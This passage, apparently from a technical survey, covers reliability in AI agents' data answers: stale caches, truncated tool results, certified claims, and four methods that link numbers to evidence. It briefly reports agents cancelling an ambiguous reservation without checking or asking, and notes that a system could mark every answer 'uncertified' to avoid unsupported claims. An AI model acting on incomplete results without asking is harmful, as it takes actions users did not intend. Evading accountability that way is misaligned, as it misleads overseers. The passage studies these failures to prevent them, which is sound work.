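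The Datalog session was most useful when Pinheiro changed the data between questions. A stored copy would then have given the wrong answer to 11 of the 16 questions. No agent made that mistake, because those using SQL and Python mostly recomputed the results. Opus, warned that the data could change, stopped storing tables and used views, which are saved queries that the database reruns each time. On the large university data, questions about chains of co-authors took 3.9 to 4.5 seconds with SQL and 0.04 to 0.11 seconds with Datalog. Updating the Datalog session after a change took a median of 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 31 milliseconds to derive the stored facts again.

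Updating stored facts can be slower than recomputing them. When an agent revised a program by dropping rules, the engine took 73 milliseconds to remove their consequences, compared with 37 milliseconds to start again. Reusing stored facts was also slightly slower than deriving them again on the two smallest datasets.

### Reusing answers to similar questions

Semantic caching stores whole answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be close to those of similar sentences, and looks for a stored question with a nearby embedding. This lets it match reworded questions, which an exact-key lookup would miss.

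Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, identify three reasons why reusing cached answers to similar questions goes wrong with industrial equipment data. The right answer to the same question can change, for example when a work order is closed between two requests for its status. Questions about Chiller 6 and Chiller 9 have nearly the same embedding but need different data. The meaning of "yesterday" also depends on the day the question is asked.

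Their system uses simple text rules to sort questions into four groups before looking for a match.

- Questions about the current state skip the cache.
- Questions that don't depend on time go straight to the similarity search.
- For questions with expressions such as "yesterday", the system works out the dates and stores them with the answer.
- Questions about fixed dates can match only answers for a compatible period.

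A small language model then scores each possible match, and the system accepts scores of at least 0.92.

On 80 test questions, the median time fell from 34.10 to 9.80 seconds. Part of the drop came from other changes, such as running independent tool calls in parallel, which also sped up questions the cache did not answer. The system reused a stored answer 36 times. Nine of these were errors, because the test question was a rewording of a question that was not in the cache. The system also failed to reuse an answer for 21 of the 48 questions that could have used the cache. There may have been more than nine errors, because the test checked only whether the original question was in the cache, not whether the system returned its answer.

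In one case, someone asked for the tonnage readings of Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020. The system returned an answer about the percentage load of Chiller 6 in June 2020, and the scoring model had scored the match 0.97. Genuine rewordings scored from 0.5 to 0.95, so no threshold could have accepted them and rejected this mismatch.

The time rules probably didn't help here, because they couldn't interpret dates such as "June 2020" and treated questions containing them as independent of time. Merchant and colleagues did not test the cache without the time rules, so it is unclear how many stale answers the rules prevented.

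A proposed next step is to extract the equipment, sensor, period and requested action from each question and first look for an exact match on those fields. For the manager's question, the key could be customer C17, March, `amount > 500` and the operations `count` and `mean`. This key is almost the same as the typed query that would compute the answer. "Over £500" and "£500 or more" would then have different keys despite their similar wording, provided the model translated each one correctly. The cache would still need invalidation, because changing the £610 order to £460 changes the answer but not the key.

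## What a tool result must report to support a claim

A stored result can go out of date, but a new result can also lead to a false statement, even when the tool has made no mistake. *TGMS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case from a database of the same name, which holds networks that change over time. An agent looked up which accounts one account could reach through a chain of contacts. There were 343, but the database returned only the first 100, its default page. The agent counted 100 rows, which was correct for the page but was not the total number of reachable accounts.

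Repeating the count would give the same wrong answer, because the operator would receive the same 100 rows. A result can mislead in the same way if other software has truncated it, it is an approximation, or it comes from an old version of the data.

### Facts that never reach the model

Many tools leave out the fact that would prevent this error. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini model to read the source code of 418 lookup tools from benchmarks, MCP servers and agent toolkits. Among the MCP server and toolkit tools that cap their results, about two in five don't indicate that more records exist, though most of these wrap a service that does. For example, Stripe marks its lists with a `has_more` flag, but a tool for listing Stripe customers drops it. The June 2025 version of MCP has no field for marking a tool result as partial.

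Zhao and colleagues also gave agents ambiguous requests, such as to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. An agent should look further or ask the user before it cancels either one. The table gives the share of runs in which agents acted without looking further or asking.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The first reservation only | 79% | 93–100% |
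| The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first, with a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) always opened the second reservation when the result included a total. When nothing in the result indicated that a second reservation existed, they almost always cancelled the first.

If every lookup available to an agent returns the same result whether there is one reservation or two, even a better model can't tell the two cases apart. Until it asks the user, the agent must cancel equally often in both. Zhao and colleagues prove this, and their test results are consistent with it. Adding a prompt instruction to show restraint made most agents cancel less often, but by about the same amount whether there were one or two reservations.

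A sign that more rows exist helps only if the agent then requests them. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, searched the logs of one MCP service and found no case in which an agent requested the next part of a truncated result. Two other sets of logs did contain such requests.

Information can also be lost between the tool and the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems. The software around the model cut long results at a fixed number of characters, which damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results. The fields always came in the same order. In the damaged results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in only 4.7%.

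In a controlled test, the cuts raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68 but did not lower accuracy, because the agent could find the faulty process in other ways. The agent has no other way to find a row total, so a tool should put it at the start of the result.

Agent frameworks can lose information too, because they convert tool results before passing them on. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 fixed results through four frameworks and found 13 cases where the converted result no longer met the requirements of a program reading it. In some cases, a structured value remained only as text. Software can't easily detect such losses without a declaration of which fields to expect, and few tools provide one. All 1,856 MCP tools counted in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*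 (2026) declare their inputs, but only 234 declare the structure of their output.

Tool results often omit the age of the data as well. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested whether AI search services answer from old copies of web pages. Only Anthropic's replies included each page's fetch time. For the other services, the researchers could not confidently tell an outdated answer from a wrong one.

In a test by *Data Facts* (2026), agents that weren't told the age of their data made wrong decisions from stale data in 37.6% of queries. Attaching the time of the last update and a period of validity to the data reduced this to 8.8%. The remaining errors came from data that had changed before its period of validity ended.

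### Descriptor, basis and obligations

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, proposes that the data system attach these facts to every result, since no other component has them. One of the two proposed records, the result descriptor, covers whether the operation finished, whether the system delivered every row, the exact number of rows if known, any approximation, and the provenance of the result. Approximation matters for similarity searches, which can miss relevant items and rarely report what share of them they found.

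The other record is the basis, which identifies what the system read. It contains the versions of the data, model, prompts and tools, as well as the valid time (the period the facts are about) and the transaction time (when the database held them). In the orders example, the count of large orders was three before the shop corrected the £610 order to £460, and two afterwards. The valid time is March for both counts, so only the transaction time distinguishes them.

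In Zhang's notation, an output is

$$o = \langle c, \pi, r, \delta, \beta, A \rangle$$

where $c$ is the set of claims, $\pi$ the plan that the system executed, $r$ its result, $\delta$ the descriptor, $\beta$ the basis, and $A$ the assumptions the agent made in interpreting the question. A claim carries obligations, which are separate conditions that must all hold for the claim to be reliable. Six of the nine in the framework concern reading data and stating results.

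| Obligation | What must hold | In the orders example | Who or what can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent fidelity | The operation matches what the user meant | "Over £500" was meant to exclude exactly £500 | A person |
| Admissibility | The plan is valid and refers to things that exist | C17 is a customer and `amount` is a column | A program, before the run |
| Execution correctness | The operation ran correctly on the stated data | The filter kept every order over £500 | The data system |
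| Evidence | The conditions of the result are known | The system returned all six March orders | The data system |
| Claim faithfulness | The result and its conditions imply the statement | "Three orders" follows from the count | A program that has the descriptor |
| Temporal validity | The answer still holds when someone reuses it | The correction to £460 flags the saved answer | A system that recorded what the answer depends on |

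The other three obligations cover when to answer, ask or abstain; whether answers stay the same when a user pushes back without new evidence; and whether actions such as changing records are safe. An agent can reduce its obligations by claiming less, since "at least 100 accounts" needs weaker evidence than "343 accounts".

### When a claim is certified

Let $R$ be the rows that the system delivered. The full result contains $R$ and possibly other rows. The possible full results are those that fit everything the system reported:

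$$\text{Rep}(\delta, \beta) = \{\, S : R \subseteq S,\ S \text{ satisfies every fact in } \delta \,\}$$

A claim is certified if it is true for every $S$ in this set and refuted if it is false for every one. Otherwise, the reported facts leave it undecided.

The idea of a certain answer comes from research on databases with missing information. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) explains that such a database can stand for a set of possible worlds, and a certain answer is one that is true in all of them. When values are missing, SQL can return answers that are not certain and leave out others that are.

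Incomplete data can still give a complete answer to some questions. In an example from *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), the database does not record which school one student attends, so a list of schools is incomplete, but a list of art students is still complete.

### 100 rows of 343

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* uses the same numbers as the TGMS case. The query returns 100 rows, and the descriptor reports an exact total of 343. Every possible full result therefore has 343 rows, which certifies the claim "343 accounts" and refutes "100 accounts". The agent can state the right total without seeing the other 243 rows.

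Suppose the agent now filters the page for accounts opened this year, and 12 rows pass. Let $j$ be the number of undelivered rows that would also pass. There are $343 - 100 = 243$ undelivered rows, so $j$ can be anything from 0 to 243, and

$$12 \le 12 + j \le 12 + 243 = 255$$

Both ends are possible. Perhaps none of the undelivered accounts are new, or perhaps they all are, and nothing in the descriptor rules out either case. The certain answer is therefore the interval from 12 to 255. More generally, if $k$ of the delivered rows pass and the exact total is $n$, then

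$$k \le \text{count} \le k + (n - |R|)$$

If the page contains every row, then $n = |R|$ and the interval shrinks to the single number $k$. Fetching another page also narrows the interval. If 9 of the next 100 rows pass, it becomes 21 to 164. It is simpler to filter in the database before it splits the result into pages, because the reported total then counts only the accounts that pass.

Without a reported total, any number of rows could be undelivered, so the count is only certain to be at least 12. The next table applies the definition to four things a system might report with the same 100 rows.

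| Claim | Total is 343 | No total | More rows exist | No more rows exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 343 accounts | certified | undecided | undecided | refuted |
| 100 accounts | refuted | undecided | refuted | certified |
| At least 100 accounts | certified | certified | certified | certified |
| Certain count after the filter | 12 to 255 | 12 or more | 12 or more | exactly 12 |
| No accounts in Ohio, if none are on the page | undecided | undecided | undecided | certified |

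Even a simple `has_more` flag is enough to refute "100 accounts".

The largest value on a page of results is always a lower bound for the largest value overall, but a mean is harder to bound. Suppose the database returns 100 of 343 orders, with a total of £50,000, and the shop never accepts an order above £2,000. The mean of the returned orders is £500. The other 243 orders could add anything from nothing to £486,000, so the mean of all 343 could be anywhere from about £146 to £1,563.

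These intervals are deliberately pessimistic because databases rarely return a random page. If a database sorts accounts from oldest to newest, most of the new ones will be on later pages. If the page were a random sample, the best estimate of the filtered count would be 12% of 343, or about 41, and a count near 255 would be extremely unlikely.

The conditions must also carry over from one step to the next. Counting the rows of a filtered page produces a single number that looks complete even if the page was not. TGMS therefore marks every later step that depends on a partial page. In a controlled test with 15 counts over truncated pages, it rated none of them "fully supported". When Zhang turned the marking off, all 15 received that rating. On the 22 development tasks, turning it off had less effect because most results fit on one page, but three answers still wrongly received full support.

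TGMS also shows why the transaction time matters. It scored 89.7% on questions about corrected records, though there were only 13 of them, each run three times. Some asked what the database had held before the correction. Two alternatives that had access to only the latest version scored zero. They never received the old version and could not have reconstructed it, so the comparison doesn't show that TGMS reasons better.

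### What no data system can certify

A data system can't certify that a query matches what the user meant. If the manager wanted orders of £500 or more but the query counted orders over £500, the certificate would be valid for the wrong question. Zhang would have the agent attach its assumptions to the answer so that the user can confirm or reject them.

A data system also cannot certify that its records match the world. If a shop assistant forgot to enter a sale, even a complete query result will omit it. The system can therefore certify that the database has no matching order, but not that the customer never placed one. A certificate depends on the parts of the system that produced it, so if a tool reports the wrong total, the system will certify that total.

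*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* proposes a framework and a research agenda but does not test a complete system. TGMS implements some of the same ideas, but its experiments don't cover all nine obligations. How much extra work the evidence requires is also an open question. An exact total may require the database to scan far beyond the first page, and in general producing the evidence for a result can take as much work as the query itself. Zhang also notes that a system could avoid every unsupported claim by marking all its answers "uncertified". The framework therefore requires measuring how many requests get an answer, how many of those answers have valid certificates, and how many are unsupported.

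### RSure-Agent: checking observations before using them

A complete, up-to-date result can still be wrong when it is an estimate. This is common in remote sensing, where agents answer questions about satellite and aerial images using tools that find vehicles, outline buildings and estimate temperatures. These tools often rely on models that make mistakes. One tool measured the small vehicles in an image at 506.6 square metres because its outline included a swimming pool. With a better outline, the area was 34.2 square metres.

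*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,229 runs by existing agents, comparing the agents' observations with expert solutions and known answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks that used tool observations | Of these, tasks with a wrong observation from a tool that reported no error | Of these, tasks with a wrong final answer that matched the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
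| EarthBench | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

The RSure-Agent system checks each observation before adding it to the history the agent reasons from. With each observation, a tool must return a status code and evidence of how it produced the observation. This evidence includes the source (such as the detection model and image resolution), intermediate results (such as outlines and pixel counts) and signs of validity (such as which pixels were usable).

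A tool result must first pass a set of fixed rules. The status must be "ok", all required fields must be present, and coordinates and statistics must be valid. Calculations that need a region must have one with a positive area, and the call must not repeat an earlier call. If the result breaks a rule, the agent receives the reason and the observation stays out of its history.

A verifier then examines whatever passes. It is the same language model as the agent, but it runs in a separate context without the agent's earlier reasoning. It gives one of three verdicts based on the question, the images and the process evidence.

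- **Accept:** the observation and its evidence enter the history.
- **Request evidence:** the agent can make up to three further calls to resolve the doubt.
- **Reject:** the system discards the observation, and the agent has to plan again.

All calls count towards a limit of ten per task. At the end, the model writes its answer in a fresh context that contains the accepted observations but none of the rejected ones.

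The verifier also receives a score for how well the tool has done on similar tasks. Suppose a tool configuration has $n$ past calls on one type of task, and $s$ of them ran properly and belonged to a task with a correct final answer. Its score for that type of task is

$$\frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

A configuration with eight past calls that all meet both conditions scores 9/10. A configuration with fewer than eight calls gets no score of its own. The scores come from 10,795 calls on 1,200 separate tasks. One way of counting objects scored 0.975, while the tool for comparing images over time scored 0.321 on detecting changes. The verifier is told to be stricter when a score is low, but a high score never replaces evidence. The score is rough because a correct observation counts against a tool if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake.

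With GPT-5, both parts of the system raised accuracy.

| Configuration | ThinkGeo | EarthBench | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 21.1% | 64.9% | 26.4% |
| Checks without past scores | 22.5% | 66.9% | 29.7% |
| Checks with past scores | 23.6% | 68.1% | 31.4% |

The gains are modest. On EarthBench's 248 tasks, the full system answered about eight more questions correctly, about three of them because of the past scores. The full system used 19% more tokens than the version without checks and took 3.6% longer on average. Adapted versions of two other checking methods, CRITIC and Tools Fail, scored 66.9% and 65.3% on the same tasks and used more tokens than RSure-Agent.

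Among tasks that contained a wrong observation, the share that ended in a matching wrong answer also fell, from between 93% and 97% without checks to between 70% and 76% with them. The two versions made errors on different tasks, so these figures don't compare identical cases.

Accepted evidence also does not guarantee a correct answer. In 520 tasks, the agent obtained an accepted observation after the verifier requested more evidence. The agent answered only 246 of these correctly.

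One of the failures resembles the case of the 100 rows. The task was to find the mean land temperature in the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the agent had only seven images, none of them from September. It identified the gap before calling any tools. The tool calculated a mean of 314.02 kelvin, which the verifier accepted as the correct mean of the seven images. The agent then tried another method, but the data for that were also missing. Because it had to choose one of the benchmark's listed answers, it took the closest, 314.56. The correct answer was 312.02. By Zhang's definition, only the mean of the seven images could be certified. An agent that was free to abstain could have reported that mean and explained what data were missing.

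## Linking each statement in the answer to its evidence

Even when an agent has the right results, a model can introduce errors when it turns them into sentences. In the orders example, the operators returned a count of 3 and a mean of 710. The model could miscopy the mean as £170 or round it to £800. It could write that £710 was the mean of all the customer's March orders, when it was the mean of the three large ones. Or it could add a figure that no tool returned, such as "up 12% on February".

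*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes mistakes like these. One agent, asked how Citibank's pension expense responds to lower rates, calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but reported an increase of $6 million. Another found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations were due more than five years ahead but called this the majority. A gate like TS-Agent's, which checks that the log contains the right kind of evidence, might not catch either mistake.

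### Right number, wrong account

Plain copying errors are now rare. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models on 540 questions about filings with the US financial regulator. Software searched the filings and did the arithmetic, while the models wrote the search queries, chose the inputs and formulas, and wrote the reports. A scoring program then checked whether the digits of each number in a report matched the cited source or, for a calculated number, followed from the cited inputs. It also checked whether the number referred to what the report said it did. A number that passes only the first check is a "right number, wrong account" error.

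One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A program that only searched the source for "256" would accept the wrong answer.

| Model | Correct digits, all filings | Wrong account, all filings | Correct digits, investors' holdings | Wrong account, investors' holdings |
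|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% | 97.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% | 97.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% | 92.9% | 34.3% |

Depending on the model, these errors made up 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed any check. Some arose before the model wrote its answer. The category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and the search often missed passages that a model needed, so a model may have had only one firm's holding to report.

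The rates also depend heavily on the scoring program. When the researchers fixed faults in it, Claude's pass rate on the second check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample of 360 claims. The analyst's judgments, weighted to represent all the claims, gave a pass rate of 88.0%, close to the program's 90.6%.

### Checking each number before displaying it

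The simplest of four recent methods for linking an answer to its evidence uses the software that displays the answer to check the link. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal, starts with a data source that returns every figure as a record with an identifier, indicator, place, date, value $v^*$ and unit. One record might hold the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024, which was 5.7%.

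When the model wants to state a number, it writes a token that contains both the number $\hat v$ and the identifier of the record. Before showing the answer, the software looks up the record and compares the two values under a policy that the application or the data provider has chosen. The policy may require an exact match, or it may allow both values to be rounded to $d$ decimal places first. It may also accept units such as "K" for thousands. Finally, it may allow a tolerance, provided that the text includes a word such as "about":

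$$|\hat v - v^*| \le \max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|)$$

Here $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ is a share of the true value. The table applies some possible policies to the GDP record.

| The model writes | Policy | Comparison | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | Exact | 5.7 = 5.7 | Verified |
| 6 | Exact | 6 ≠ 5.7 | Warning |
| 6 | Round to whole numbers | 6 = 6 | Verified |
| 5.2 | Round to whole numbers | 5 ≠ 6 | Warning |
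| about 6 | Tolerance of 5% | 6 is outside 5.415 to 5.985 | Warning |
| 6.4 | Round to whole numbers | 6 = 6 | Verified |
| 5.7, without a token | Any | No record to compare | No mark |

The sixth row shows a weakness in the rounding rule. The rule rounds both values, so a model could write 6.4% and still get the verified mark. Rounding only the value in the record would prevent this.

A model cannot mark a number as verified by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the display software ignores such text. Solatorio proves that every verified number matches a record under the chosen policy, and that every other number stays unverified. The proofs are short because these properties follow directly from the design.

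The guarantee covers only the number, not the words around it. If the model wrote that *unemployment* in the Philippines was 5.7% and attached the GDP record, the two values would match and the sentence would get its mark. Readers could find the mistake by opening the details behind the mark. The figure of 256 shares for Point72 would pass in the same way.

The method also depends on the model to write the tokens. Solatorio warns that if the model often leaves them out, many correct numbers will appear unmarked and the system will look unreliable. The World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository provides code, including display components and a ready-made connection to the bank's Data360 service.

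### A graph from the data to the conclusion

Many answers include conclusions as well as numbers, and a conclusion can't be matched to a single record. In *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a graph of its evidence while it analyses data in Python. The graph's data nodes are files and Python variables, and its claim nodes are sentences. The links between nodes arise in three ways.

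- **Automatic tracing:** when the agent's code calculates a variable from other variables, the software works out which ones it used.
- **`bind`:** the model writes a sentence with one or more gaps and names a variable for each, and the software fills in the values.
- **`infer`:** the model writes a new claim, names the earlier claims it rests on and gives a reason.

At the end, the model selects the claims that form its answer. Anyone who doubts one can follow the links back to the data.

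In one example, a manager asks which of three warehouses to restock first.

| Warehouse | Stock | Daily demand | Delivery time | Days until empty | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 6 days | 4 | −2 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 4 days | 10 | 6 |
| C | 90 | 15 | 3 days | 6 | 3 |

Python calculates the last two columns. The agent uses `bind` to state that warehouse A will run out in 4 days, that it has a gap of −2 days, and that its shortage risk is the highest of the three. It then uses `infer` to conclude from these claims that A should come first. If the manager disagrees, perhaps because A is about to close, they can easily find the step they dispute.

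The working system stores the claims and the agent's code, but not every link between variables, so tracing a variable to its source means reading or rerunning the code that produced it.

The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work this way. A larger model first wrote example solutions, and Qwen learned from single steps as well as complete solutions. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward code that ran, inferences that another model judged valid, and good final answers.

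To measure the result, Jin and colleagues define a Grounding Rate. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims. Software then retrieves the most similar pieces of evidence for each one, and a model judges whether they support it:

$$\text{Grounding Rate} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims in the answers}}$$

VeriGraph scored 87.61%, nine points above the best baseline, GPT-5.4 in an ordinary agent loop with Python (78.52%). The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 59.52% in the same loop. The paper describes VeriGraph's lead over the strongest such baseline as 14 points, but that is its lead over Claude 4.5 Opus.

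Part of that lead may come from how the measure works. An ordinary agent's evidence is the transcript of its run, including its code and the output, while VeriGraph's evidence is the set of claims in the graph, which the agent wrote itself. A false claim in the graph can therefore support the same false claim in the answer.

The team also removed parts of the training one at a time. The overall score in the table averages results on four data-analysis benchmarks.

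| Version | Overall score | Grounding Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| No training on single steps | 69.34 | 72.33% |
| No training on complete solutions | 37.78 | 95.01% |
| No reinforcement learning | 70.42 | 85.29% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer | 65.35 | 76.46% |

The version with the highest Grounding Rate was by far the worst at answering questions. It had learned to attach statements to variables but not to solve the tasks, so its statements could be well supported but useless. Rewarding only the final answer gave worse results on both measures than using no reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to a length bias, in which longer correct solutions influence training more than shorter correct ones and so encourage unnecessary steps.

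### A traceable claim that is probably wrong

VeriGraph's other worked example is a report on a set of card payments. One claim in the report is that fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. The claim links back to a column called `rate`, whose smallest and largest values are 10 and 99.

But nobody charges a shop 99% to process a payment. A record from the same dataset in *DABstep* (2025) has a rate of 19, stored as a plain whole number without a unit. A sample report in *DS-STAR* (2025) gives the formula for using it:

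$$\text{fee} = \text{fixed amount} + \frac{\text{rate} \times \text{transaction value}}{10{,}000}$$

A rate of 99 therefore means 0.99%. On a payment of €100, the variable part of the fee is between 10 and 99 cents, whereas the claim implies €10 to €99. The software filled in 10 and 99 correctly, but the model added the percent signs when it wrote the sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk, noting that the check on `bind` "enforces provenance, not semantic truth".

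Miscopied and invented numbers are also still possible. The agent's instructions forbid typing numbers into a `bind` sentence by hand, but the software rejects a sentence only if it has no gaps. It would accept "The mean was £{m}, up 12% on February", where the 12% is typed by hand. Conclusions written with `infer` cannot have gaps, so the model has to retype any number it uses there. For longer reports, a model rewrites the selected claims as prose. The graph was meant to make this step safe, but the step still relies on an instruction not to invent facts.

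### A quotation for every input

FinVerify checks an answer after another agent has written it. A language model reads the question, the sources and the answer, and lists the numbers that went into the answer. For each number, it must copy a passage from the source and note the period, unit and company. Software then checks that the passage occurs in the source and contains the number. If not, it discards the passage, and the number counts as unsupported.

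The model therefore can't support a number with an invented quotation, but it can still attach the wrong year or unit to a real quotation. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

FinVerify then uses fixed rules to decide which of five sets of checks apply. These test whether the information was available at the relevant date, the numbers come from the source, the numbers are comparable, the accounts add up, and the formula is the standard one for the measure. FinVerify accepts the answer only if every applicable check passes. It rejects the answer if a check proves a violation, and abstains if a check lacks the evidence to decide.

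One test answer gave Texas Instruments' total current assets for 2025 as $8,946 million. The verifier's model reconstructed this as 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102. The sum is correct and all four numbers were in the source, so repeating the addition would not have revealed that an item was missing. But the company's filing also includes a machine-readable formula for the total, which has a fifth component, inventory of $4,804 million. The correct total is $13,750 million, so FinVerify rejected the answer.

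The team tested FinVerify on five sets of answers known to be right or wrong and compared it with a language model that simply judged each answer. Coverage is the share of answers that FinVerify accepted or rejected, and accuracy is the share of those decisions that were right.

| Test set | Coverage | Accuracy | Accepted answers that were right, FinVerify | Accepted answers that were right, model as judge | Right answers that FinVerify accepted |
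|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 81.2% | 70.3% | 76.7% | 56.4% | 41.3% |
| FinQA | 86.2% | 81.6% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 82.2% |
| TAT-QA | 93.5% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| FinanceBench-67 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 87.9% | 69.7% | 64.4% |
| XBRLFiling | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

XBRLFiling is close to an ideal case for FinVerify because its questions ask for subtotals and the companies file both the components and the formulas. FinQA and TAT-QA provide only a passage and a table, and FinVerify found few of the errors on them. On TAT-QA, it rejected four of the 59 wrong answers.

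A verifier can also have high coverage and lose many correct answers, because coverage includes rejections. Agent Finance Reasoning, which contains long answers from agents, is the test most like real use. FinVerify accepted 69 of its 167 correct answers, rejected 65 and abstained on 33. A firm that published only accepted answers would lose more than half of the correct ones, and almost a quarter of the answers it published would be wrong.

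The comparison with the judge is uneven because FinVerify had access to company filings that the judge did not on three of the tests. The team also designed its checks after studying the wrong answers in Agent Finance Reasoning, so results on new questions might be worse.

### Proof as the condition for "verified"

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) introduces the strictest method, a system called EG-VAR. It uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. EG-VAR can mark a claim as verified only if the kernel has accepted a proof of it.

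The first step is to translate the question into a formal goal. For the count of the manager's large orders, it would look roughly like this:

$$\Sigma\,(v : \text{Value}),\ \text{Evidence}\ \text{Verified}\ (\text{CountWhere}\ \text{amount}\ c\ v)$$

This means "find a value $v$, together with verified evidence that $v$ is the number of rows that meet condition $c$". The condition would include the customer, the month and `amount > 500`.

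The model then calls tools. Each time a tool returns a result, the software records it as a statement in the proof file. The model cannot create such statements itself. Other rules, called lifts, define what the contents of a particular table mean. In a table of moon craters, for example, a lift specifies that the `name` column identifies the crater, so the row with the largest diameter gives the name of the largest crater.

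From these statements and lifts, the model writes a proof that 3 is the right value. If it tried to prove 4, the kernel would reject the proof, and the model could try again. After a fixed number of steps without a valid proof, the system abstains. The system publishes the value in the accepted proof, so the model cannot miscopy it.

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 unambiguous questions from TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables. EG-VAR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered all 120 correctly. The same model got 114 right (95%) with the same tools but no proofs, and 107 when it read the table without tools. This comparison favors EG-VAR, because it received a formal goal prepared in advance for each question, while the other versions had to interpret the wording.

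Another test changed one or two cells in a source table so that it contradicted what the model had learned in training. Some changes were extreme, such as a GDP of $50 for Italy. Others were subtle, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 meters, which makes it shorter than Monte Rosa. The results table shows how many answers out of 20 followed the altered source.

| Method | Sonnet 4.6, extreme | Sonnet 4.6, subtle | Haiku 4.5, extreme | Haiku 4.5, subtle |
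|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the table, no tools | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Tools without proofs | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Sonnet was faithful to the source in 80% to 90% of cases with tools alone and in 50% to 80% without them, compared with 100% for EG-VAR. Its unfaithful answers all matched the real world instead of the table. Haiku, the weaker model, reached 100% with tools alone, so proofs helped only one of the two models.

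In practice, nobody prepares a formal goal for every question. When Ren had the model write the goals for the 120 questions, the results were weaker.

| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 (84.2%) | 105 (87.5%) |
| Question turned out to be ambiguous | 5 (4.2%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Error in the benchmark's answer | 2 (1.7%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Wrong formal goal | 4 (3.3%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Abstained | 3 (2.5%) | 6 (5.0%) |
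| Gave up | 5 (4.2%) | 0 |

Sonnet answered 101 questions correctly with proofs, compared with 114 with tools and no proofs. Even if all the ambiguous questions and benchmark errors counted in its favor, the 101 would rise only to 108. The proofs made each verified answer easier to audit but reduced the number of correct answers.

The wrong formal goals are rare but the most worrying outcome, because the kernel accepts a valid proof of the wrong goal.

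### What gets through, and at what price

The four methods respond differently to the same mistake. The table shows the results of applying their published rules to four faulty versions of the agent's answer about the March orders, assuming each method had been set up for the shop's data.

| Fault in the answer | PCN | VeriGraph | FinVerify | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean appears as £170 | Warning | Impossible in a gap that software fills, possible in a number the model retypes | Rejects it if it can recalculate the mean | No proof |
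| £710 appears as the mean of all March orders | Verified | Accepts it | Rejects it if its model notes correctly which orders the mean covers | No proof |
| "Up 12% on February", with no calculation | No mark | Accepts it if the sentence also has a gap | Abstains | No proof |
| The count covers orders over £500, but the manager meant £500 or more | Verified | Accepts it | Accepts it | Verified, if the formal goal contains the same mistake |

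The methods that catch more mistakes need more preparation or give fewer answers. PCN checks each number with a single lookup, which adds almost no work when it displays an answer, but it needs a source that supplies figures as labeled records. VeriGraph needs a specially trained model. FinVerify works with answers from existing agents, but someone has to review the answers on which it abstains and the correct ones it rejects.

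EG-VAR requires the most preparation. One table of country populations needed 63 lifts, and a wrong lift could cause a false answer to be certified. In Ren's project, language models proposed and criticized the lifts, and Lean checked them. An outside auditor would have to read the lifts and about 1,000 lines of general Lean code. The same lifts work for every later question about that table, so the effort could be worthwhile for official statistics that thousands of people consult. For a spreadsheet that a manager opens once, the preparation would take far longer than checking the answer by hand.

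## Clinical calculations with and without calculators

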